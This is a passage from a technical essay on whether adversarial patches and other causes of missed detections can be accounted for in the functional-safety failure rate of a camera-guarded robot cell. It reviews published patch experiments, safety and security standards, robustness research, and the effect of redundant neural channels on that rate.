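Digital tests can exaggerate a patch's success much more than this. Many researchers paste a patch into a photograph, then rotate, shrink or tilt it to imitate other views. Yuan and Zhang (*AdvScene*, 2026) compared this method with photographs of real patches in seven places. In close views from the side, the pasted patches often succeeded where the physical ones almost never did. They also reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions and moved a virtual camera around a fixed patch. A patch that worked from the view its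 maker had chosen often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances.

### Distance and viewing angle

Other physical tests also found that a patch's effect depends on its position, but the distance at which it worked best varied between tests. In 540 frames filmed with a phone for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the detector's average precision rose from 60 per cent right next to the patch to 85 per cent at 9 metres, so the patch became less effective with distance. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people wear a patch 24 centimetres square, which worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at half a metre, and better from straight ahead than from 30 degrees to either side. They made only 20 attempts at each combination of distance and angle, so even if all 20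 had succeeded, the true success rate could have been as low as 86 per cent.

Distance also makes people harder to detect when there is no adversarial patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports this for life-sized cut-outs of people, both with no patch and with a random one. A miss at long range is therefore not necessarily caused by the adversarial pattern.

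The angle is more relevant to the robot cell, whose camera looks down at the floor. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, the pattern worked almost every time when the camera looked down at up to 60 degrees, but only 57 per cent of the time when it looked almost straight down, because the head and shoulders then hid much of the torso. They recommend mounting cameras at more than 45 degrees, but in their results the angle made little difference until it exceeded 60. Two earlier garment patterns still hid people more than about 75 per cent of the time from almost directly above, so a steep camera angle is not enough protection by itself.

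In real tests at a distance of 3 metres, patterns made for two older detectors worked from most directions but almost never from certain angles behind the wearer. A wearer who turned while walking in could pass through one of these angles and be detected.

### Whole approaches

The formula requires the chance of missing someone for a whole approach, which few physical tests measure. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test that comes close. A car drove slowly towards a person from 20 metres away until it touched them. The detector, YOLOv4-tiny, found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but when they held a printed patch, it missed them continuously from 4 metres away until the collision, for more than two seconds.

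The car must have averaged less than 2 metres per second over those last 4 metres, which is close to the robot cell's assumed walking speed. At ten frames a second, the cell's detector would have missed the person in about 20 consecutive frames, and it has only five frames in which to stop the arm. The experiment shows that a complete miss is possible, but it is too small to show how often one would happen.

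Huang and colleagues measured longer sequences in simulation, with a camera 4.5 metres above a road junction. For each sequence, they recorded the longest run of frames in which YOLO-v2, another older detector, missed the person. The median of these runs was about 11 frames and the maximum about 29.

They also tested trackers, which follow a person from one frame to the next and so might bridge such gaps. With the pattern, the longest loss rose from 10 frames to 74 for one tracker and from 8 to 47 for another. For a third, which relies more on earlier frames, it was 13 frames with or without the pattern. A fourth was hardly affected because it follows a patch of the image without using a detector, but it would not help in the robot cell, where a person must first be detected on arrival.

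These trackers lost even people in ordinary clothes for 6 to 13 frames at a time, long enough for a worker to reach the arm.

The tests by Huang and colleagues give an m of roughly a tenth to two thirds for a walking person, so at PL d the cell could tolerate one patterned approach every 13 to 73 years. A different detector or camera position could move m outside this range. Unlike the rate r, however, m has an upper limit of 1, so the interval never has to be longer than the 114 years needed for an attack that always works.

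### Why an attack has no stable rate

Unlike the rate at which a relay contact welds shut, r depends on what an attacker knows. A worker who is tired of resetting the arm might learn that a certain shirt keeps it running, wear the shirt every day and tell his colleagues. r could then be zero for ten years and rise to several approaches an hour.

The two factors also influence each other, since a shirt that works gives people a reason to wear it. A manufacturer that measures r while patches are unreliable therefore cannot assume that r will stay the same when patches improve.

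Risk analysts have debated this problem for terrorism. Some multiply the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences, as an engineer would for a storm. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, object that analysts cannot produce valid probabilities for attackers' actions, because attackers often know things that analysts do not. Parnell, an analyst quoted in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, adds that treating an adversary's decisions like natural hazards may underestimate the risk, because adversaries observe weaknesses and adapt. He prefers to model what attackers want and how they would respond to each defence.

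Some deliberate acts do have usable rates. Insurers put a rate on burglary because there are many burglars and a long record of their crimes. The manufacturer of a new kind of sensor has no such record of attacks, and any record it collects may go out of date when someone publishes a better adversarial patch.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that NAPGuard, a patch detector, removed a printed patch from real images. When Huang and colleagues tried NAPGuard on 525 images of each of several patterns, it flagged one older pattern in 378 images but their own new pattern in only one. A miss rate measured with this defence against older patterns would have been far too low for the new one.

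Security engineers usually grade an attack instead of counting attacks per hour. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) notes that a common security standard, ISO 27005, uses "likelihood" in place of "probability". It also describes both the causes of an attack and the weaknesses it exploits as systematic. Functional safety does not assign failure rates to systematic faults.

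In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply both methods to neural perception in cars, treating crafted inputs as a hazard in the safety analysis and as a threat in the security analysis. One threat is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. They rate its feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get physically close, and its impact as high, because it could cause a crash. The resulting risk rating is high, which means the developers should address the threat, but the rating cannot be added to a PFH.

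### Between safety and security standards

The standards for machines mostly treat deliberate attacks as a matter of security rather than safety. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes clauses of IEC 61508 that require the hazard analysis to cover malevolent or unauthorised action as well as ordinary faults. If the analysis finds such action reasonably foreseeable, the team should separately analyse security threats and then vulnerabilities. For guidance, the standard refers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. The chapter criticises IEC 61508 for not requiring any specific action to make a system secure.

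IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a report on using the two series together, separates a safety domain from a security domain. It also defines a security environment as an area where all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective. A safety engineer can then calculate a failure rate assuming that the equipment is in such an area.

The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industry, states this assumption explicitly in a safety specification. The specification covers no measures against malevolent attacks, and its compliance tests exclude security, but the Foundation states that the risk of such attacks must be adequately reduced for the specification to be meaningful. A threat analysis of the final application has to provide that reduction.

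This division works well for someone who breaks into the network and changes the camera's pixels, but less well for a printed shirt. IEC TS 63074, a 2023 specification on security in machines' safety-related control systems, concentrates on intentional malicious actions. Its countermeasures include checking users' identities, controlling what they can do, protecting data and restricting its flow. None of these would stop the shirt, because its pattern enters through the lens like any other part of the scene.

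The specification also excludes intentional changes to hardware and foreseeable misuse by physical manipulation, such as bypassing a safety device. For misuse, it refers to other standards, including IEC 61496, which covers light curtains and similar sensors, and ISO 14119, which covers interlocks on guards. But a worker in a patterned shirt has not touched the control system, and he may not be malicious if he only wants to avoid stopping production.

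His behaviour is more like taping down the switch on a guard door than like hacking, so a manufacturer could reasonably treat it as foreseeable misuse. The safety team would then still be responsible for it, but would respond by making the misuse harder rather than by estimating how many workers will try it.

Car engineers face a similar classification problem. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses a patch that hides a stop sign as an example of a triggering condition under ISO 21448, even though that standard excludes deliberate security attacks. Their reason is that the patch and ordinary changes in light, weather or sensor noise expose the same weakness, which they call brittleness. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it gives no estimate of how often such a patch would occur in operation.

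### Clothing that hides people by accident

If no one is trying to fool the detector, r depends on whether ordinary clothes and objects can have the same effect as a crafted input. The clearest evidence that they can comes from tests on cars. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes trials in which the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit track. In some trials, the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, arranged like those on road workers' clothing. The table gives the average speed reduction for two of the cars with low-beam headlights. Each cell gives the figures for no street lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux, in that order.

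| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% |
| White | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Neither car slowed for the strips. The third, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every trial but one, a trial with the strips in which it slowed by 82 per cent. So clothing that people wear to be seen can make a production system miss them for a whole approach, and a system with a different design can avoid the problem.

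IIHS does not know why the two systems failed, so the result cannot be attributed to a neural network. The dummy also wore black under the strips, whereas real safety clothing is usually bright orange or yellow.

Reflective clothing is common in factories, which makes this type of failure both more serious and easier to find. If one worker in ten wore reflective strips that always made the robot cell's detector miss the wearer, the arm would fail to stop about once an hour. A test of 30 approaches by randomly chosen workers would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one worker wearing such strips.

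Problems caused by fixed objects are even easier to find. A poster or shiny panel in the camera's view is there for every approach, so if it made the detector miss half the people who walked past it, a few trial walks would probably reveal the fault. A visitor's jacket with a print that happens to have the same effect is much harder to find, because it may appear only once.

Some evidence suggests that a print, even a busy one, is unlikely to hide its wearer by chance. Huang and colleagues compared their optimised pattern with plain white, plain grey and random noise on the same rendered clothes. YOLO-v2 missed or badly located 14 per cent of people in random noise and 17 per cent of those in white, compared with 90 per cent of those in the optimised pattern. For Faster R-CNN, a larger detector, the figures were about 6 per cent for both random noise and white, and 79 per cent for the optimised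 pattern.

A few patterns are weak evidence about the millions of prints that people might wear. At ten approaches an hour, a print that hid its wearer half the time would have to appear in fewer than one approach in five million for the system to stay within PL d.

A pattern that looks ordinary can also have some effect. Huang and colleagues filmed people wearing NatPatch, a design optimised both to look natural and to fool detectors. The detector missed walking people in about 15 per cent of frames. If frames were independent, it would miss a person in all five frames in about seven approaches in 100,000, but this would rise to about 15 per cent of approaches if each miss persisted through all five frames. No one knows how many ordinary prints come as close to a patch as this deliberate design does.

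### Whether the term can be left out

One view is that without an attacker, crafted inputs add a negligible amount to the dangerous-failure rate. Making a patch takes a long search, random patterns do not have the same effect, and even a good patch works poorly from some angles. Ordinary conditions also seem to cause far more misses. Huang and colleagues found that in simulated scenes on a clear night, 31 per cent of detections failed for people who wore no adversarial pattern.

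The opposing view is that nobody should set a term to zero if they cannot put a limit on it. The first view makes a strong claim. A cell running day and night over a working life of 20 years operates for 175,200 hours. If the patch hides its wearer half the time, PL d allows an expected 0.35 patterned approaches in that period. Since a worker makes about ten approaches a day, the manufacturer would have to believe there is less than about a 4 per cent chance that anyone will wear such a shirt to work on even one day in those 20 years.

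For accidental patterns, this belief is reasonable in some workplaces. If everyone wears the same overalls, the manufacturer can test the overalls, and only visitors and new equipment remain uncertain. In a warehouse where people wear their own clothes, the belief would be little more than a guess.

But accidental patterns do not need a separate term. They are part of the operating distribution, so a count of missed approaches includes them whether or not anyone recognises the cause. A manufacturer that recorded 30 million representative approaches without a miss would have an upper limit on the combined rate of misses from kneeling workers, dark clothes and prints that happen to prevent detection. Without such a record, none of these contributions has a known limit, and there is no reason to assume that prints contribute nothing. Abrecht and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires developers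 to account for what rare cases add to the remaining risk.

Tests of ordinary approaches put no upper limit on the rate of deliberate attacks. Leaving attacks out of the PFH is defensible if the manufacturer states that the figure applies only where nobody tries to defeat the detector, and if someone has addressed the risk of attacks separately. Including an invented attack rate would be worse, because the PFH would then seem to account for attacks when it does not.

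The manufacturer has more control over m than over r. A rule about workwear makes patterned clothing easier for a supervisor to notice. A second camera may help if the same pattern does not also fool its network. A light curtain across the open side of the cell would stop the arm whatever the person was wearing.

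## Whether adversarial weakness undermines a measured failure rate

If a robot cell's manufacturer has recorded 30 million representative approaches without a miss, and nobody enters the cell wearing a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, crafted inputs add nothing to the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). But an assessor might still trust the measured rate less if a researcher can hide a worker from the network by changing each pixel by two brightness levels.

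This doubt applies even without an attacker. People recognise a worker by the head, limbs and outline, and a change of two brightness levels affects none of these. If the network misses the worker after such a change, it probably relies partly on something else. For example, the camera might sharpen its images and leave a thin bright edge around dark overalls, and the network might have learned to look for that edge. All 30 million approaches would contain the edge, because they came from the same type of camera. If a firmware update then changes the sharpening, the network may start missing people, even though the images look the same to everyone in the hall.

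The argument is that the network relies on cues a person would not use, and these cues easily disappear when conditions change, so adversarial weakness is a sign that a measured failure rate will not last. Experiments support the claim about cues quite well, but give much less support to the idea that adversarial weakness predicts how a network copes with natural change.

### Training on robust and on non-robust features

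The best-known evidence for such cues comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the animal in it looks. If the two possible labels are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

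Here E is the average over images x. The feature is also robust if it still tends to agree after someone makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this stricter condition is non-robust. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so it does not favor a tail or ears over a faint pattern that predicts equally well.

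In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images so that they contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. For each original image, they took another image at random and adjusted it until the network's last internal layer responded to both in almost the same way. They gave the adjusted image the original's label, then trained a new network on the whole set in the ordinary way. They also built a comparison set using the features of an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on real test images. (An attack of length 0.5 changes each value by about 2.3 brightness levels on average.)

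| Training images and method | No attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust features, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust features, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The network trained on robust features classified nearly half the images correctly under the weaker attack, although its training data contained no adversarial examples. A network's vulnerability therefore depends partly on the patterns in its training images.

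In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random class for each training image, added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network report that class, and labelled the image with it. A person would see ordinary pictures with mostly wrong labels, yet a network trained on them classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, when guessing would give 10 per cent. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9 per cent.

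A little information from visible shapes could have leaked into the random labels, so a second version of the experiment used a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one. Every dog was labelled a frog, for instance. A network that learned from visible shapes would then misclassify real test images. The new network still reached 43.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the ImageNet classes, which is hard to explain unless the tiny changes contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

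The result with random labels also holds outside everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated that experiment on five kinds of medical image. Networks trained only on non-robust features reached 59 per cent accuracy on microscope images of tissue, where guessing gives 11 per cent, and 82 per cent on a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50.

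One of Ilyas and colleagues' checks weakens the argument against measured rates, because it shows that a cue can be invisible to people and fragile under attack but still work after a natural change in the data. They took the networks that had learned only non-robust features and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected later. The network trained with random labels fell from 63.3 per cent accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set to 55 per cent, and the one trained with the fixed rule stayed at 44 per cent. Both did better than the usual relation between accuracy on the two test sets would predict.

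### How much these cues explain

Some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher constructed some that a network could learn nothing from, and they accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that the patterns should be called features. They trained networks on robust and non-robust image sets, using labels in some cases and in others using methods that need no labels, such as diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They then measured how much of its usual accuracy each method kept. On a set of small ImageNet pictures, robust features kept 88 per cent of the accuracy with labels and 86 per cent with a diffusion model. For non-robust features, the figures were 64 and 14 per cent. They conclude that non-robust features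 are shortcuts specific to a training method. They also found that networks trained on robust features were much less resistant to stronger attacks than the 2019 results suggested.

The detector in the robot cell learns from labelled images, so it could use these shortcuts even if they are of little use to a diffusion model. The finding makes the shortcuts seem more accidental, as a sceptical assessor would suspect, but it does not show that they disappear when conditions change.

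A newer explanation is based on how networks store features, and it does not require strange cues. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and many researchers assume that the layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of those numbers. A list of 512 numbers allows only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a layer can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because only a few features are active in any ordinary image, so they rarely interfere with one another.

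The strength that the layer reports for feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i)

where a_j is the feature's own strength and the sum is the interference from every other feature i. The product v_j · v_i measures how much the two directions overlap.

Suppose the feature for a person has strength 1 when a worker is in view, and 100 unrelated features each overlap with it by 0.1. If an ordinary image fully activates two of them, they change the person feature's reading by at most 0.2, and the network still detects the worker. An attacker can instead activate all 100 at strength 0.1 and choose each sign so that every contribution lowers the reading. Together they subtract 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which cancels the worker's signal. With random signs, the same activations would typically change the reading by only about 0.1. Crafted and random changes differ in the same way in the half-space model, but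 here the difference arises inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they changed the data so that the networks used more superposition, the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, ResNet18, they could only estimate superposition indirectly, from how well a second network could reconstruct a layer's activations using a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't change superposition directly in a real network, so they don't know how much of its vulnerability to adversarial examples superposition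 causes.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in small artificial networks to calculate the best possible attack on them. Attacks found by an ordinary search pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks without it can be vulnerable too.

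If superposition is the main cause, an adversarial example gives less reason to doubt the measured rate. The network might recognise workers by sensible features and fail only because an attacker has activated them in a combination that, according to Stevinson and colleagues, never occurs in natural data. A change in the hall would matter only if it activated many more features at once. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could also explain the experiments with wrong labels, since an attack would activate combinations of features that are useful in ordinary images. Nobody has settled which explanation accounts for most adversarial examples in a large detector.

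### Whether robust networks cope better with natural change

If adversarial weakness were a good sign of fragility, networks that resist attacks should also keep more of their accuracy when conditions change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this on 204 ImageNet networks. They had to allow for the fact that a more accurate network usually does better on any test, so they calculated

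effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the standard test

The new images included ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. For networks with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on these photographs with effective robustness under attack. The correlation was −0.05, or practically none. When they used artificial corruptions such as blur and noise instead of attacks, it was 0.24.

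Almost every network lost accuracy on the new photographs, whether or not it resisted attacks. The best result for a network trained on far more data was a loss of 7.5 percentage points, compared with a normal loss of 8.6. The results on the new photographs, rather than those on the attacks, therefore give an assessor good reason to doubt that a measured rate will carry over to new data.

Video was an exception. Taori and colleagues scored each network by its worst answer among neighbouring frames that look alike to people. On two video collections, adversarially trained networks scored 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than their standard accuracy would predict. However, adversarial training had lowered standard accuracy so much that, for one common network design, the ordinary versions still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points higher on the worst frames. The measure is also stricter than the robot cell needs,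 because it counts one bad frame as a failure, while the cell has five usable frames to detect a worker in.

Those networks are old, but a larger recent comparison had the same result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) examined 326 networks and found no statistically significant correlation between resistance to attack and robustness to either corruptions or unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches. It also compared 11 networks with adversarially trained versions. The table shows the average share of clean accuracy that each group kept.

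| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82% | 74% |
| Share kept under attack | 12% | 52% |
| Share kept with corruptions | 66% | 62% |
| Share kept on unfamiliar kinds of image | 60% | 63% |
| Decisions based on shape, not texture | 29% | 72% |

The last row comes from images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Adversarial training made the networks rely much more on shape, as people do, but neither change in robustness to new conditions was statistically significant. Across all 326 networks, though, those that relied more on shape tended to do better on unfamiliar kinds of image. The type of cue a network relies on may therefore matter, even though resistance to attack is a poor measure of it.

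Training can make a network more robust to adversarial attack but less robust to image corruptions. Hesse and colleagues examined a training recipe with 600 passes through the data. With this recipe, the share of their accuracy that 19 networks kept under attack rose from 12 to 47 per cent, but the share they kept on corrupted images fell from 50 to 6 per cent.

The largest comparison for detection, the task in the robot cell, is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 61 object detectors on a collection of everyday photographs. Detectors that scored well on clean images also tended to score well on corrupted ones, but scores under attack did not correlate with scores on corrupted images. The corruption score is each detector's worst result over many corruptions, and nearly every detector failed on a few of them, including fog and some kinds of motion blur. Such uniformly low scores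 make a correlation hard to see, although the findings were the same with average scores. The evidence is also limited because all the corruptions were artificial and the scores combine missed objects with false alarms.

Mouton and colleagues' results on medical images are the best evidence for the opposing view. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes for two of their five tasks.

| Task and training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
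|---|---|---|
| Tissue under a microscope, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue under a microscope, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Here, discouraging non-robust features made the networks much less sensitive to changed conditions, as the sceptical argument predicts, but it also lowered their accuracy on clean images by more than ten percentage points. The adversarially trained network would make fewer mistakes overall only if corrupted images made up more than about 37 per cent of the tissue images, or 24 per cent of the retinal scans. In a hall where conditions are normal nearly all the time, a person detector trained this way would therefore miss more people than a standard one.

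These results could be consistent with the larger comparisons. Mouton and colleagues changed only the training method, used images of 32 by 32 pixels, and did not train any network on the corruptions. They suggest that training on the corruptions could narrow the gap. The larger studies compare networks that differ in many ways, so a modest effect could go unnoticed. The effect also depends on the type of corruption. In earlier tests on photographs, adversarial training helped with noise but reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that the effect depends on how easily the features separate the classes and how strongly the training data link the right feature with an irrelevant one.

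All these networks make mistakes on at least several per cent of images. No one has tested whether a miss rate as low as one in ten million changes with conditions in the same way.

### A wrong rate, a fragile rate and an uncertain one

An assessor who says that an adversarial example "undermines" the measured rate could be making one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the rate is wrong today, that it is right today but will no longer hold after a change, or that it may be right but warrants less confidence.

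An adversarial example does not make a failure rate wrong if the rate was measured on a large random sample of actual operation. If the network relies on the bright edge around overalls, and that edge is there in every approach, the network detects people and the count is correct. The rate could be wrong if the test images came from a different camera model, but recording approaches with the installed camera would reveal that mistake more directly than an attack would.

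Fragility is a more serious problem, because the PL d limit leaves very little room for periods of worse performance. Suppose the network misses one approach in 100 million under normal conditions, but one in 1,000 after a change in the light or the image processing. By the same formula as for crafted inputs, the rate at ten approaches an hour reaches 10⁻⁶ if the changed conditions apply for about 9 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, or 47 minutes a year. A network that stays well below the limit in normal conditions can therefore exceed it because of a single hour a year in changed conditions. But an adversarial example does not show that such conditions will occur, or that the miss probability would rise to one in 1,000 if they did.

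Doubt about whether a test represents future operation reduces the confidence it can support. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the test is representative and, if it is, 95 per cent sure that the network meets the limit. The test then supports only about 86 per cent confidence overall. A test ten times as large could bring the 95 per cent close to 100, but it could not raise the total above 90, because more approaches under the same conditions provide no evidence about different ones.

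How far an adversarial example should reduce that 90 per cent depends on how surprising it is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the rate will hold change by the factor

P(attack succeeds if the rate will hold) / P(attack succeeds if it will not)

If attacks succeed against practically every network, both probabilities are close to 1 and the assessor learns almost nothing from a successful attack. This is the case for networks trained in the ordinary way. In Mouton and colleagues' tests, every network without adversarial training fell to 0.04 per cent accuracy or less under attack. A manufacturer who reports an adversarial example for the robot cell's detector has therefore shown only that it is vulnerable, as other detectors are.

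A sceptic can reply that all such networks deserve less trust, so 90 per cent was too high to begin with. That is a fair point about neural networks as a group, and the assessor should then lower the figure once, before seeing any results, and not again each time someone finds another adversarial example.

A more selective test would provide stronger evidence. Suppose the manufacturer searches for the most harmful image change that could happen in the hall, such as slightly different sharpening. If this search would fool 90 per cent of networks whose measured rates will not hold but only 30 per cent of the others, then fooling the network lowers the probability that its rate will hold from 90 to 75 per cent (from odds of 9:1 to 3:1).

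### Using adversarial results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the robot cell, the manufacturer might argue that the network missed nobody in 30 million approaches, that those approaches represent future operation, and that the miss probability is therefore below 10⁻⁷. The adversarial example belongs in the safety case as a counterargument to the assumption that the test represents operation. The manufacturer then has to explain why that assumption still holds.

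The usual answer, a list of the conditions that the test covered, may leave out things that affect the network's output. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the conditions that engineers describe in words, such as weather or time of day, from the pixel values that a particular sensor produces under them. As a sensor ages, the pixel values can change while every described condition stays the same. A test plan that covers all postures, clothes and light levels could therefore miss the change in sharpening, because nobody thought of it as a condition.

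The attack can help find such gaps. If the successful changes are mostly in fine detail, the manufacturer could record approaches with different lenses, compression settings and firmware versions. If a slight overall darkening is enough, the obvious test is with ageing lamps. If the network still detects people under all these variations, the manufacturer has a specific answer to the counterargument. Adversarial training alone would be a weaker answer, because resistance to attack is a poor predictor of robustness to natural change.

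The assessor could also ask for a safety margin. If the variations increased the miss probability by up to a factor of ten, the assessor could reasonably require a measured limit of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁷. The test would then need about 300 million approaches without a miss, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cells nearly three and a half years. The margin would also cover only the variations that somebody had tried.

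Restricting the operating conditions may be cheaper. A robot cell is indoors and has one fixed camera, so the manufacturer can specify the camera model, firmware, compression and lighting, and require a new validation when any of them changes. The controller can stop the arm if the picture becomes darker or blurrier than any test image. Cars lack this advantage because they have to cope with whatever weather and roads they meet.

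A monitor could also check for unusual activity inside the network. In Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 tests, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, which would be easy to detect, but a simpler attack raised it only to 128. A monitor that counted these features could therefore miss some harmful inputs, and nobody has shown that it would respond to a natural change that makes the network fail to detect people.

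### What field data can answer

A defender of the measured rate can object that these problems are not specific to adversarial examples. Any black-box estimate, meaning one that uses only a system's inputs and outputs, assumes that the test conditions will continue. A relay tested in a dry laboratory may fail sooner in a damp factory, but engineers still estimate its failure rate and correct the estimate using records from operation. According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 similarly requires carmakers to monitor vehicles in operation to check their estimates and find new risks as the surroundings change.

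The objection is right about the remedy, but the comparison with relays leaves out that engineers don't have a list of conditions to control for a neural network. For a relay they do, because they know from physics that heat, damp and vibration shorten its life. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the conditions that matter for a network may be invisible to people, which makes field data more important for a network than for a relay.

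Counting missed people in the field detects a change quickly only if the change is severe. If a new lamp raises the miss probability to one in 1,000, a cell with ten approaches an hour will miss someone after about 100 hours on average. If the probability rises only to one in 100,000, the first miss will take about 10,000 hours, more than a year, and throughout that time the cell's dangerous failure rate will be 100 times the PL d limit. If a firmware update caused the same fault in a thousand cells, the first miss among them would occur after about ten hours, but a lamp affects only the hall it is in.

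Missed frames give a much earlier warning than missed approaches. Suppose the change raises the per-frame miss rate from 1 to 10 per cent. Ten approaches an hour with five usable frames each produce 400 frames in an eight-hour shift, so the number of missed frames rises from about 4 to about 40. The manufacturer would notice on the first day. If misses were independent, the first missed approach would still be more than a year away. The controller can usually detect missed frames automatically, because later frames show that a person was already there.

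This method does not work when something hides a few people from the network completely and leaves everyone else unaffected. The network would miss those people in later frames too, and the record would look normal, so only a second system, such as the light curtain, could count them.

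## Redundant neural channels and shared vulnerabilities

The manufacturer could give the robot cell a second camera with its own neural network, and stop the arm when either network reports a person. If each channel misses a person in one approach in 1,000 and the two fail independently, both miss the person in only one approach in a million. The arm would also stop for either network's false alarms.

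Redundancy would also make testing much easier. The cell is allowed to miss one approach in ten million, so each of two independent channels could miss one in about 3,200. By the formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 11,700 approaches without a miss by either channel. At ten approaches an hour that takes seven weeks, compared with 340 years to test the pair as a single system. For automated driving, the paper gives a reduction in the labelled images needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million with two independent subsystems, in the most favourable case.

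All of these savings depend on the channels failing independently, but two networks that detect people in images of the same floor may well miss the same people.

### The share of failures in common

Redundant hardware can also fail together. For example, two contactors (the heavy switches that cut power to the arm) may sit in the same overheated cabinet. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. IEC 61508-6, the part of the standard that contains calculation methods, describes it with a β factor, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p,

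P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

An engineer finds β by scoring the design against a checklist of measures, such as separating the channels and protecting them from heat and moisture. For sensors, β is between 1 and 10 per cent.

ISO 13849-1 uses a simpler check, which gives a design up to 100 points for measures against common-cause failures and requires at least 65. Electromagnetic compatibility and protection from contamination together count for 25 points, diversity for 20 and physical separation for 15. Two copies of the same network on separate computers could therefore score 80 points and pass without any diversity, although they would make identical mistakes on identical images.

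Ding and colleagues apply both methods in their study of the walking robot. They require the redundant parts of its external safety equipment to score at least 65 points, and in a cross-check under IEC 62061 they set β to 0.1, which they describe as conservative. The redundant parts in their reference design include a two-channel emergency stop and a pair of contactors, and none of them is a neural network.

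Even this β would remove most of the benefit of redundancy in the robot cell. With β at 0.1 and each channel missing one approach in 1,000, both would miss about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate if they failed independently. To meet PL d, each channel could miss only one approach in a million. Demonstrating that would take about three million approaches without a miss, or 34 years in one cell.

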